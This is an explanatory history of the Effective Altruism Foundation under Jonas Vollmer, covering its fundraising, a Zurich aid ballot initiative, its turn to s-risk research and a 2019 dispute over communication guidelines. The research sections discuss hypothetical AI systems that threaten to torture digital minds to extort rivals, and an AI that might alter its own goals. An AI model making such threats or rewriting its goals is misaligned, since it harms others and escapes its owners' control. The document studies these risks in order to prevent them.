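# Jonas Vollmer's leadership of the Effective Altruism Foundation

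## The foundation's Swiss origins and its early projects

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a charity with legal entities in Switzerland and Germany. Jonas Vollmer helped build it and led it until June 2020. In its early years, EAF raised money from poker players, launched ballot initiatives on foreign aid and animal welfare, and supported student groups. It later gave up most of this work for research on preventing extreme suffering in the long-term future.

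The foundation took its name from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The movement's members compare causes as different as malaria nets, campaigns against factory farming and research on the dangers of advanced AI, and ask where an extra franc or year of work would achieve the most.

EAF paid particular attention to suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. On a strict version, no number of additional happy lives makes up for one life of torment. Milder versions only give suffering more weight than happiness.

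An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond any that has existed. Suppose two advanced AI systems with opposed goals come into conflict, and one threatens to create an immense number of digital minds in agony unless the other gives way. If the threat fails and the system carries it out, an s-risk has come true. (This example assumes that digital minds can suffer, which is unsettled.) An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. One can occur without the other, since humanity could survive into a future that contains vast suffering.

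### From a humanist group to a foundation

EAF grew out of the Swiss branch of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German foundation that, according to its *Think Tank for Humanism and Enlightenment*, promotes a secular, evidence-based alternative to traditional religion. Much of the German foundation's work was criticism of the churches. According to its activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2011*, its spokesman gave one of the main speeches at a Berlin demonstration of about 15,000 people against a visit by Pope Benedict XVI. The same year, the foundation gave its €10,000 ethics prize to the philosophers Paola Cavalieri and Peter Singer for their campaign for the basic rights of great apes. Singer's writing on the duties of the rich towards the distant poor influenced much of effective altruism. The German foundation and its Swiss branch later ran a joint project on effective altruism, described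 on the Giordano Bruno Stiftung's page *Effective Altruism*.

The Swiss branch, GBS Switzerland, was an association in Basel. EAF's transparency page gives no founding date for it, and the earliest accounts there cover 2013. A sister association, Effective Altruism Switzerland, obtained tax-deductible status slightly earlier, so it received some large early donations and employed some of the staff. EAF's *Annual Financial Statement 2016* dates the foundation's charter to 24 July 2015. GBS Switzerland handed over all its activities and funds that November, and the sister association dissolved in December. According to EAF, the Swiss foundation has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024.

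Several people can claim to have founded EAF. On his personal website, Lucius Caviola calls himself its co-founder and previous director. In an undated notice, *Adriano Mannino is leaving the Effective Altruism Foundation*, EAF called Mannino a co-founder and "the main creative mind behind many of our activities". He resigned as president of the board, partly over strategic differences with the management. He must have resigned before June 2017, since Lukas Gloor was president and Vollmer vice-president by then.

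Vollmer had sat on the board since 2015. The date he became executive director is less certain. EAF's *Annual Review 2017* mentions a "change in executive management at the end of 2016" but names neither the person who left nor the successor, and EAF's *Our plans for 2017* doesn't name them either. The most likely reading is that Vollmer took over from Caviola then, but this is an inference.

### The organisation Vollmer took over

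Most of the money in the early years went to other charities. Grants made up 62% of the CHF 795,369 that the two associations allocated in 2014, and 65% of the CHF 1.12 million that they and the new foundation spent in 2015. Research was a small but growing part of the work. In 2016 the board gave half of all unrestricted donations, CHF 438,622 out of CHF 877,918, to the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), more than any other project received. FRI, which was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, was EAF's research project on reducing suffering in the long-term future. EAF announced in 2018 that it would prioritize research.

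EAF also doubled its staff in 2016, from about 12.5 to 25 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one), and opened a headquarters in Berlin. The new management concluded that the organisation had grown too fast without adequate long-term planning. By the end of 2017, staff had fallen to 18.5 full-time equivalents, with about half of the drop due to letting go of one project, Sentience Politics.

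Sentience Politics campaigned for animals through Swiss direct democracy. EAF dated the project's launch to 2014 in the annual review, while the *Timeline of effective altruism*, which relies on the project's own website, gives 2013. The earlier date is probably right, since about a quarter of the 2013 expenses went to the project. It began to expand internationally in the second half of 2016, but EAF abandoned the expansion early in 2017 and that June announced that the project would split into two independent organisations. One kept the name and the Swiss campaigns, with Vollmer as a volunteer on its board. The other, the Sentience Institute, took over the research on animal advocacy with a starting grant of $60,000 from EAF.

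Voters in Zurich and Lucerne approved measures on sustainable food with 60% each, but 67% of Basel's voters rejected a similar one. EAF's annual review presented the Zurich vote as a success for animals, but Vollmer later wrote in an online comment that the original proposals had mentioned plant-based food, while the versions that passed said only "sustainable" or "environmentally friendly". He added that nobody at EAF had found time to evaluate the effect of the approved versions. The two most ambitious initiatives failed after the split. A national ban on factory farming won 37% of the vote in 2022, and a proposal in Basel to give primates basic rights won about 25%.

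Research on wild animal suffering had also started inside Sentience Politics. EAF kept it as a separate project with its own budget until January 2019, when the project merged with Utility Farm to form the Wild Animal Initiative.

EAF's other work in 2017 was community building, fundraising and research. It supported local groups across the German-speaking countries, and its Berlin conference drew 350 people, up from about 250 the year before. Vollmer and two colleagues taught workshops for more than 120 scholars of the Studienstiftung, Germany's most prestigious scholarship foundation. FRI's Max Daniel gave a talk on s-risks at an EA conference in Boston, which brought the idea wide attention in the movement. Gloor, also at FRI, published an argument that reducing suffering should take priority over creating happiness.

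EAF put its 2017 fundraising at around $5 million. The items listed in the review account for a little over $2 million of that, and a matching campaign among poker players was still running when the review was written.

The review also lists ten mistakes, some of them trivial, such as an overpriced office design. A first attempt at strategic planning in early 2017 largely failed because it was too comprehensive and rigid. The talks over Sentience Politics dragged on and strained both sides. In July EAF overestimated its funds and had to correct its financial plans a month later. It had hired interns whom nobody had time to supervise, and had spent months trying to extend its poker fundraising to other industries after it had evidence against the idea. Several of these errors stem from having too many projects, a problem EAF had admitted a year earlier, when it wrote that it had spread its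 resources too thinly.

### Poker players and the counting of donations

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) asked professional poker players to give part of their winnings to highly effective charities. GBS Switzerland started it with a group of players in the summer of 2014, around the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. The pitch was that players who make a living by maximising expected winnings would readily see the case for maximising the expected good of a donation. About 50 professionals joined within months. In 2017 two of REG's co-founders, Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov, won a team event and donated half of the $273,964 prize. Ben Pollak gave $105,000 that year after finishing third in the main tournament.

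Some donors would have given their money without EAF's work, so EAF tried to estimate how much of what it raised was "counterfactual", meaning that it would not have been donated otherwise. The *Review of fundraising activities of EAF in 2018* describes how it did this for the year's largest item, a matching campaign called the Double Up Drive, which brought in $5,437,174. Half came from the players who matched other people's gifts, and EAF counted that half in full because these players had learned about effective altruism through REG. For other donors of $10,000 or more, it looked at their giving history and asked the donors and the charities. Where it had no information, it assumed that only 10% of the gift was due to the drive. It applied the resulting average, 15%, to the smaller donors. In total, EAF counted $3,251,377, or 60% of the money raised, as counterfactual.

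In 2018, REG's counterfactual donations came to $5,160,435. EAF subtracted $68,505 in expenses and $150,000 in opportunity costs, an estimate of what the staff could have donated had they taken very well-paid jobs instead, which left $4,941,930. About 34% of the money went to longtermist charities, which work to improve the long-term future.

REG would have been a very good use of staff time even if the true figure were half as large. But the estimate depends heavily on a few people. The $2.7 million in matching funds makes up more than half of it, and counts in full only if those players would not have found effective altruism another way. EAF acknowledged that some donors probably would have, but did not adjust the estimate. The 2018 result also came mostly from relationships formed in earlier years, since EAF had cut the time it spent on REG and was no longer looking for many new donors.

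EAF's other fundraising service did much worse on the same test. Donors in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands could not deduct gifts to most foreign EA charities from their taxes, so they gave to EAF, which passed the money on. To estimate how much of this was additional, EAF treated the deduction as a discount on giving and assumed that a 1% fall in the price of a donation raises donations by about 1%. This yields the formula

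additional giving = A × (1 − √(1 − t)),

where A is the sum donated and t the donor's marginal tax rate. At the German rate that EAF used, 33%, about $18 of every $100 counts as additional. At the Swiss rate of 17% it is about $9. Of the $2,494,210 that EAF passed on in 2018, the formula credits it with $385,609. After expenses and opportunity costs only $57,851 remained.

### The Zurich ballot initiative

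Vollmer's personal involvement is clearest in a campaign to change how the city of Zurich spends money on foreign aid. In Zurich, 3,000 handwritten signatures are enough to force a binding vote. EAF began collecting them in May 2016 and submitted them in November. The initiative would have required the city to give 1% of its budget to highly effective aid organisations, selected through independent research, particularly randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign an intervention and compare the results. The city's aid would have risen from about $3 million to $87 million a year.

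In *Fundraiser*, Jonas Vollmer (2016) asked donors to pay for the campaign. He estimated a 9% chance of success and valued a win at $350 million in donations to the best global health charities. The expected gain was thus about $30 million, some 300 times the cost, with a range of 2 to 4,000 times. A commenter suggested polling voters and perhaps asking for a smaller share. The reply was that good polls were hard to get, and that asking for less would make little difference to the odds because voters were unlikely to think in numbers.

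That judgement was wrong. The city council and influential charities found the sum extreme and disliked the insistence on trials, and Swiss voters tend to follow the council's recommendation. Vollmer (2020), in *EAF’s ballot initiative doubled Zurich’s development aid*, put the original text's chance of success at that stage below 1%. He blamed internal disagreements that EAF had not taken the time to resolve, and admitted relying too much on point estimates in 2016.

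What saved the project was a standard feature of Swiss politics, the counterproposal, a milder text that the authorities put to the vote instead. The city's first draft contained nothing on effectiveness. On 28 June 2018 Vollmer presented the case to the council's financial commission and persuaded its members to make significant changes, in return for a promise to withdraw the original. The new text allowed for $5–17 million a year, with exceptions when the city runs a deficit, and tied grants to "the available scientific research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness". The council backed it by 79 votes to 38. Noémie Zurlinden, a doctoral student in development economics, and Patrick Stadler, a former aid official, ran EAF's side of the campaign, and on 17 November 2019 the measure passed with 69.7% on a turnout of 36%. Vollmer expected the aid budget to rise from around $3 million to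 around $8 million a year. (Caviola's website has the vote committing 1% of the city's budget, which was the original demand.)

Vollmer estimated that the initiative cost about $220,000, nearly all of it the value of senior staff time. He put the present value of the extra aid at $20–160 million, or $80–1,100 for each dollar spent, assuming the increase lasts around 50 years. Because city aid goes largely to ordinary projects, he estimated that each dollar spent did as much good as $1.40–50 given to the top charities of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities by cost-effectiveness. At the low end, the initiative did only slightly more good than donating the $220,000 to those charities would have. He added that it looked less attractive to longtermists, because the money could only go to global development.

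Andreas Schneider, a reader, objected that the calculation left out the cost to Zurich's residents, who would pay through higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and that some moral views reject tax-funded aid however well it works. Vollmer doubted that including the cost would change the numbers by more than 10%, unless one made strong assumptions, such as that Zurich already spends its marginal budget effectively on an important cause. He granted that an analysis that did not judge policies by their consequences alone might reach a different result. But he counted the harms that rich countries have done to poor ones, for example through colonialism and tax havens, as a reason in favour of aid, and thought it unclear whether such considerations, taken together, weaken or strengthen the case.

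The other objection is harder to answer. A commenter asked whether the effectiveness clause had any force, since a motivated politician could read it to cover almost anything. Vollmer replied that citizens probably could not sue over it. He was relying on the academics already on the city's grants committee, friendly council members who could file motions, and a few hours of expert attention a year. EAF later hired someone to follow up for a couple of hours a month. The budget increase is valuable even if the clause does nothing, but whether EAF made Zurich's aid more effective depends on how the city has applied the clause. In 2025 a reader asked in the same comment thread how Zurich was spending the money, and got no reply.

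## The turn from fundraising and community building to s-risk research, 2018–2019

By the time Zurich voted on foreign aid in November 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had stopped launching projects of that kind. In its review of 2017, it still called itself a "project incubator" that would run a variety of projects. Two years later, it was a small organisation in London that mainly researched s-risks from AI.

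### Three annual plans

Vollmer posted the Effective Altruism Foundation's plan for 2018 on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. It was an update from the whole foundation, so it doesn't show which decisions were his. The foundation treated research as one of its three main projects. It planned to spend 33% of its budget on FRI, 28% on community building, 24% on fundraising and the rest on research on wild animal suffering.

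EAF still supported 32 local groups in the German-speaking countries and expected to hold another conference. But it now wanted existing members to engage more deeply, and cared less about recruiting new ones. It also wanted to spend less time on poker, because REG already worked with the two largest online poker sites and extra effort no longer brought in noticeably more money. EAF had failed to extend the model to other industries, and planned to advise wealthy donors and foundations instead.

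Stefan Torges became co-executive director alongside Vollmer in 2018. In *Our plans for 2019*, he and Vollmer put research first. They handed most community building to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN) and the local groups. REG and the tax-deduction service continued, but expanding them was no longer a priority. Donors could no longer earmark gifts for one project, with possible exceptions for large gifts, so someone who wanted to pay for REG's running costs now paid for s-risk research as well.

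Vollmer alone wrote *Our plans for 2020*, which is on the website of EAF's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk. By then EAF was looking for another organisation to take over its tax-deduction service and had dropped the idea of advising wealthy donors. That idea had looked promising in 2017, when EAF expected its consultations to lead to donations of $10–20 million, though it thought most of this money would probably have gone to effective charities anyway. A year later, EAF reported that most of its talks with major philanthropists had been unsuccessful.

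| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | CHF 953,679 | $925,000 | $994,000 |
| Planned staff (FTE) | 14–19 | 12 | 7.4 |
| Budget per FTE | CHF 50,000–68,000 | $77,000 | $134,000 |
| S-risk research | One of three main projects | Main priority | Main priority |
| Poker fundraising | Best opportunities only | No expansion | No expansion |
| Tax-deduction service | Kept | No expansion | Search for a successor |
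| Advice to wealthy donors | More resources | Kept, to fund research grants | Dropped |
| Community building | 3–4 FTE | Handover to CEA, LEAN and local groups | Handover complete |

The 2018 figures include 2.5 staff who worked on wild animal suffering before that project left EAF. Between 2019 and 2020, planned staff fell by 38% while the budget rose by 7%, so the cost per FTE rose by 74%. Vollmer explained that living in London is much more expensive than in Berlin and that EAF no longer had free office space. These reasons may not account for the whole increase of $57,000 per person, because workshops, scholarships and running a charity in several countries cost about the same with seven employees as with twelve.

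FRI's research topics narrowed over the same period. The plan for 2018 still included the general public's beliefs about population ethics, the branch of ethics that deals with how many people should exist and how well off they should be. The main topics in the next plan were decision theory, bargaining between AI systems, and measures to limit the damage if an AI system failed. By the end of 2019, the programme centred on conflict between AI systems.

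### Why s-risks, and why conflict between AI systems

The argument for this focus starts from the longtermist aim of improving the long-term future. If the future could contain far more minds than have lived so far, it could also contain far more suffering. People who give suffering extra weight have an obvious reason to work on preventing that, but Vollmer thought others could have reasons too. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could still support the work if they thought s-risks were not unlikely compared with very good futures, or that too few people were working on them. In the plan for 2019, Torges and Vollmer called the neglect of s-risks a stronger reason for the work than pessimism about the future.

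AI mattered to EAF's s-risk research because of scale. EAF expected most s-risks to involve artificial sentience, since software that can suffer could run in enormous numbers of copies. It also expected that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, might shape civilization for a very long time.

EAF distinguished three possible causes of s-risks: malevolence, accident and conflict. It chose to focus on conflict mainly because of threats. Even an AI system that is indifferent to suffering can gain by threatening to cause it if a rival cares about preventing it, and the threat works better the more the rival cares. Making AI systems obey their operators would not solve this, because obedient systems can still fight on behalf of operators who are in conflict.

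This is the weakest step in the argument. EAF wrote that it believed conflict to be among the most important, tractable and neglected sources of s-risks, but this is hard to check. Vollmer's own plan also lists topics outside the research agenda that he considered very important. They include sadism and "near misses", in which developers get an AI system's values almost right and the small error produces something terrible.

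EAF also had to choose between research and advocacy. It had earlier spent some of its effort persuading people of its moral views. According to Vollmer, researchers concerned with x-risks and those concerned with s-risks hardly worked together until 2018, although both groups worried about AI, and EAF's work got less attention as a result. After asking others in the movement for feedback, EAF cut back its public moral advocacy in favour of research, which Vollmer said it considered more pressing anyway. Another reason for the change was that EAF did not yet have many concrete measures to advocate. In 2019 it also agreed guidelines with a major funder's programme officer on how to write about the long-term future.

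The case against the change is that EAF was good at raising money. In 2018, REG brought in about $1.7 million for longtermist charities, nearly twice EAF's entire budget for 2019. An hour spent on EAF's own research would have to be very valuable to match that. EAF answered that poker fundraising had stopped growing, and that its fundraising methods suited established charities better than the individual scholars and little-known research groups it now most wanted to fund. EAF kept REG running, so it did not have to give up the existing donations. It did give up the chance of finding another source as good as poker, but its failures in other industries suggest that this chance was small.

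### The research agenda

Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics, was the main author of the new programme's agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020). Clifton asked how to prevent "cooperation failures" between powerful AI systems or between the people who use them. Such failures, which include war and carried-out threats, destroy value that the parties could have kept.

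One of Clifton's models is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. Each driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, since the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. He worried that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might similarly race to commit to threats before their rivals.

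Rational agents could agree on the likely result of a war instead of fighting it, so why they would ever fight is a puzzle. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 20. War is then worth 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker. If they let a trusted simulation award the territory with the same odds, the values rise to 60 and 40. This example, which adds numbers to Clifton's algebra, shows that countries can avoid war even when they cannot divide the territory. That leaves two standard explanations for war between rational agents. They may be unable to commit to a settlement, or each may have private information about its strength and a reason to bluff.

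AI could change both conditions, because software may be able to inspect other software and bind itself to a course of action. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate, but each gains by betraying the other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates when the two programs are identical and betrays otherwise, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program.

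The same abilities could make threats more dangerous. Once a victim has refused, carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener and gains them nothing, so the victim can often refuse safely. This protection disappears if a machine has irrevocably committed itself to carrying out the threat. Clifton acknowledged that research on commitment might therefore make threats more effective, and wanted the agenda to include work on the harms it might itself cause.

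The rest of the agenda covers the likely balance of power between AI developers, experiments with existing machine-learning systems, how people bargain with machines, and the foundations of decision theory. Much of it consists of open questions.

### How a surrogate goal would work

The agenda's most unusual proposal is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what its owners care about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The name comes from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which gives the example of a strong desire to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across.

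Suppose an AI system manages money for people who want to prevent suffering. A rival system demands some of the money and threatens to torture digital minds if it doesn't get it. The owners now make their system give the same weight to preventing the sphere as to preventing the torture. The table applies Clifton's payoffs to this case, listing the owners' result first and the rival's second. If the rival makes no threat, both get 0.

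| | Rival threatens torture | Rival threatens to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| The AI refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 |

Threatening the sphere is never worse for the rival, and it is slightly better if the AI refuses, so a rational rival picks the sphere. If the AI refuses one threat in five, the owners' average loss falls from 6 to 4, because the threats that the rival carries out now produce only platinum spheres. The rival's average gain rises from 3.60 to 3.62, so it has no reason to resist the change.

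This works only if the AI takes the sphere seriously. If it knew that the sphere was harmless and always refused, the rival would go back to threatening torture. With these payoffs, if the AI refuses 20% of torture threats, it can refuse at most about 20.3% of threats about the sphere before the rival does better by threatening torture again.

The rival also has to believe that the AI has the new goal. Clifton expected this to be difficult because advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify. Baumann suggested that systems might one day verify each other's goals through accurate simulations, or that developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start. The goal should not interfere with the AI's ordinary work, so he chose something that almost never occurs.

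Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had a similar idea independently, argued that it fails because the modified system would have a reason to change its goals again. Once it truly cares about the sphere, it has a reason to protect the sphere with another surrogate goal, and so on. Clifton also saw a drawback in this, since each new goal has to be a little more attractive to threaten than the last, and the owners could end up giving away much more. Baumann thought the system could avoid the problem by committing not to change its goals again, but admitted that it isn't clear how to implement this.

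Even a perfect surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. In the example, the AI gives in four times out of five, and its owners still pay each time. The proposal only removes the worst outcome, but preventing that outcome is most of what matters to an organisation concerned with astronomical suffering. Oesterheld later developed a more general and rigorous version called "safe Pareto improvements", and researchers have since built surrogate goals into agents based on language models. He and Clifton also contributed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a broader report on conflict, collusion and other risks from interacting AI systems.

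### The appeal to donors

At the end of 2018, EAF had enough reserves for 18 months, and Torges and Vollmer told undecided donors that this was a reason to give elsewhere that year. They still wanted more donors, because a very small number provided 80% of EAF's funding.

A year later Vollmer set three conditions for donors. They should want to prioritize the long-term future. They should accept at least one of the reasons for working on s-risks: some form of suffering-focused ethics, the view that s-risks are not unlikely compared with very good futures, or the view that the work is neglected and reasonably tractable. They should also have significant confidence in EAF's strategy, which could mean giving transformative AI at least a 5–10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He advised everyone else to give to EA Funds, which makes grants on donors' behalf, or to a donor lottery, in which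 donors pool their money and a randomly drawn winner decides where it goes.

A reader of the 2019 plan on the EA Forum asked what EAF's research offered that other organisations concerned with the long-term future did not. EAF replied that the difference was "just the philosophical focus", which in practice meant conflict involving AI systems. The case for EAF as a separate research group therefore depended heavily on the argument about conflict.

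The same reader asked for evidence that the research was useful. EAF pointed to the good reception of Max Daniel's talk on s-risks and to citations in the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. It added that critics found the presentation of its research too long and broad, and the research likely to seem absurd to readers. The citations show that some academics took the questions seriously, but not that EAF had made much progress in answering them.

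### Workshops, grants and a move to London

EAF held three workshops on s-risks from AI in 2019. The first, in Berlin in March, was a two-day meeting for junior researchers. In May, 21 researchers in AI safety and strategy, including people from DeepMind and OpenAI, met in the San Francisco Bay Area for two and a half days. They rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and the logistics 4.5, and estimated on average that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. The third, near London in November, was a three-day workshop for both junior and more experienced researchers. Vollmer wrote that several participants in these workshops became more involved in relevant research. That matters more than the ratings, which show only how satisfied people who had chosen to attend were.

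EAF launched the EAF Fund in 2018 to pay for research outside the organisation, and the fund made two grants that year. In 2019 it held its first open application round and awarded six more, worth $221,306 in total. Another $600,000 remained unspent, so Vollmer advised donors interested in the fund to support EAF itself. The money went unspent partly because of a failed hire. EAF had wanted an operations analyst and a research analyst to work on grants, and made two job offers. One candidate declined, and the other left the job or lost it within months. Vollmer concluded that EAF should have hired more slowly and understood the roles better first.

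EAF hired Clifton part-time and moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, where a team of six settled in Primrose Hill, near other researchers and EA organisations. A report by Torges on unusually productive research teams had convinced the management that its researchers should work closer together. Some opponents of the move thought EAF had not considered it carefully, and Vollmer admitted that it had explained the decision badly. By then he no longer sat on the board. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Investment Policy* (2019) lists five board members, with Ruairí Donnelly as president, and does not include Vollmer.

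Torges had also pointed out in his report that EAF lacked research leadership. At the end of 2019 the team still had no lead researcher with academic and management experience, and Vollmer hoped that Clifton would take the role in mid-2020. This was a serious gap for an organisation that had made research its main purpose. In 2018 EAF had admitted that it hadn't done enough to consolidate its internal research or publish an agenda. In 2019 it produced the agenda and some papers on decision theory, and shared nine internal articles and working papers with workshop participants. Vollmer nevertheless wrote that it had again fallen short of its goals for written research.

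The way EAF changed direction caused some of the trouble. Torges and Vollmer wrote in 2018 that it had changed strategy too slowly, even after realising that its fundraising didn't suit the work it now considered most important, so staff had spent time on the wrong things. Management then underestimated how much the change would alter everyone's daily work. EAF also still had no reliable routine for annual planning, three years after its first attempt had largely failed.

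The change also affected local groups in the German-speaking countries, which had relied on EAF for years. In August 2019, EAF realised that it had not done enough to hand over national coordination in Germany smoothly, and it had to put more resources into work it had planned to leave.

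## The 2019 communication guidelines and the dispute over them

EAF's new research depended partly on people who worked mainly on preventing human extinction. They had expertise in advanced AI and access to large donors, but had only recently begun to work with s-risk researchers. One obstacle to this cooperation was suffering-focused ethics. If the future will contain more suffering than its happiness can make up for, having no future would be better, and a reader might conclude that someone should bring about human extinction.

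In 2019 EAF wrote guidelines for people worried about suffering on how to write about the long-term future. Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker, responded with a counterpart for people worried about existential risks. Both documents circulated privately until a critic wrote about them that October.

### What EAF asked of suffering-focused writers

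Lukas Gloor and David Althaus began writing EAF's guidelines with the two executive directors in March 2019. In the version of 10 September, *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) argued that three beliefs are dangerous in combination. Someone might try to cause extinction, or obstruct those working to prevent it, if they think the future will probably contain more bad than good, believe they should maximise expected value by their own lights whatever common sense or other people's values recommend, and take these ideas literally, looking for unconventional ways to act on them.

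EAF already discouraged people from acting alone against everyone else's values, and it regarded taking ideas seriously as central to effective altruism. The authors therefore wanted people to advocate the remaining belief, pessimism about the future, less. This is open to challenge, because pessimism may be correct, and it leads to violence only in people who also hold the other two beliefs. The authors answered that some people will hold those beliefs despite EAF's best efforts. They also wrote that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. They argued that the best case for s-risk work rests on strong moral assumptions or on neglectedness, so it does not require pessimism.

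EAF had reasons of its own to be careful. An attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and could increase suffering. It would also ruin the reputation of everyone associated with suffering-focused ethics. By cooperating, EAF could expect joint retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, advice from senior colleagues and better access to large donors.

The main advice was to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. Writers should picture their least sophisticated reader and consider how others might garble the argument in retelling it. If a text's central ideas made causing extinction seem praiseworthy, or suggested ways of doing it, writers should reconsider publishing it, though they could still share it among researchers.

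EAF asked anyone who still wanted to discuss the fundamental questions to "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best opposing arguments and, where appropriate, to add that many effective altruists accept those arguments. The suggested references included Beckstead's doctoral dissertation and works by Theron Pummer and Carl Shulman. EAF also asked writers to promote compromise between people with different values, to use graphic descriptions of suffering only where the argument needed them, and to put honesty before cooperation when the two conflicted. The advice applied to scholarly publications, social media and personal blogs.

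The last part dealt with violence. Beckstead supplied examples to show what EAF would not tolerate. Robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause would cross the line, but stealing a laptop for the same cause or lying to donors as a charity director would not, because neither is violent. Vollmer and colleagues still wanted the movement to discourage such acts. They asked readers to tell Vollmer about anyone who advocated, pursued or was seriously considering serious violence. He and Gloor also offered to comment on drafts, so Vollmer helped apply the guidelines as well as write them.

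### Beckstead's counterpart

In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead asked writers to acknowledge that humanity could avoid extinction and still have a tragic future, for example through conflict between AI systems. He asked them not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. He also asked them to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average, or that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist.

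Beckstead asked writers to mention ways to reduce astronomical harms where appropriate. He put this request in bold because it was especially important to EAF, but writers were to do so only if they were comfortable with it, their audience was open to unusual ideas, and they followed EAF's guidelines.

Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's text: Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. Shulman and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Will MacAskill and Toby Ord endorsed it as individuals. EAF's guidelines did not list any endorsers, though several organisations had commented on them.

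### The Open Philanthropy grant

Open Philanthropy recommended that EAF receive a grant of $1 million over two years, with Beckstead and Claire Zabel as investigators. The foundation Good Ventures dates the award to July 2019, the month Beckstead finished his guidelines. At $500,000 a year, the grant equalled about half of EAF's 2020 budget, though some of the money was for EAF's own grantmaking.

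In its explanation of the grant, which does not mention the guidelines, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work so far. It thought that speculative work focused on suffering could be counterproductive without careful communication. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share.

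Vollmer connected the two more directly in the Effective Altruism Foundation's plan for 2020. He wrote that EAF expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and he gave this grant as an example. EAF therefore regarded the money as at least partly a result of the guidelines. This does not show whether Open Philanthropy had made the guidelines a condition of the grant.

### Simon Knutsson's criticism

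On 18 July 2019, Torges sent both documents to Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University and former FRI researcher who was still listed on FRI's website. Knutsson objected to them, asked EAF to remove him from the website, and published a long essay on 16 October, which he later expanded. Knutsson (2019) accused EAF and Open Philanthropy of working behind the scenes to influence which ethical ideas people discuss in public. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also wrote that he had heard, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed them.

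According to Knutsson, Torges asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges let the matter drop. Critics of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is all that matters, have long objected that it would favour destroying the world. The paper replies that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of well-being, face a similar problem, because they should kill everyone and replace them with happier beings if that would raise the sum.

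Another allegation involves Vollmer and a 6 September EA Forum post that quoted Knutsson's paper. Knutsson reported that Vollmer had spoken to the poster beforehand, and had told Knutsson that he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Torges also contacted a professor who was holding a seminar on pessimism about the future, though Knutsson didn't know what Torges told him. None of these incidents shows that EAF stopped a publication. But a suggestion from people who have just received a large grant, and who make grants themselves, carries more weight than ordinary advice from a colleague.

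Knutsson also doubted that fear of extremists was the whole motive. He argued that Beckstead and several of the endorsers had themselves promoted moral views that could justify killing for the sake of a good far future. He suspected that Beckstead had used the grant to spread his own ethics and suppress competing views, but offered no direct evidence. He said he was not accusing anyone at EAF of malicious intentions.

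The best evidence in the essay is Torges's message of 18 July. In the passage Knutsson quotes, Torges called the guidelines a "coordinated effort" and accepted that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He described what EAF was getting in return: it had commented on important texts by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about x-risks, and Beckstead had invited people to its May workshop. So the two sides had an understanding about what each would write, though the quoted passage contains nothing about money.

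A week later, Torges asked whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson wasn't comfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic. He compared this with the reservations of "GPI", Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. EAF had listed the institute among the organisations that Beckstead's guidelines were meant to reach, but it is not among the endorsers.

On 2 November Knutsson sent Torges written questions, which Knutsson (2019) published ten days later. He asked whether anyone outside EAF had influenced the suggested references and whether the July version had used stronger wording. He also asked what part Beckstead had played and whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had indicated that guidelines would make a grant more likely or larger. According to Knutsson's summary, Torges replied that he couldn't share further information. Knutsson then sent simpler questions, including whether the grant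 depended on EAF not publicly endorsing pessimism about the future. Torges answered that EAF was not interested in engaging with him on the issue.

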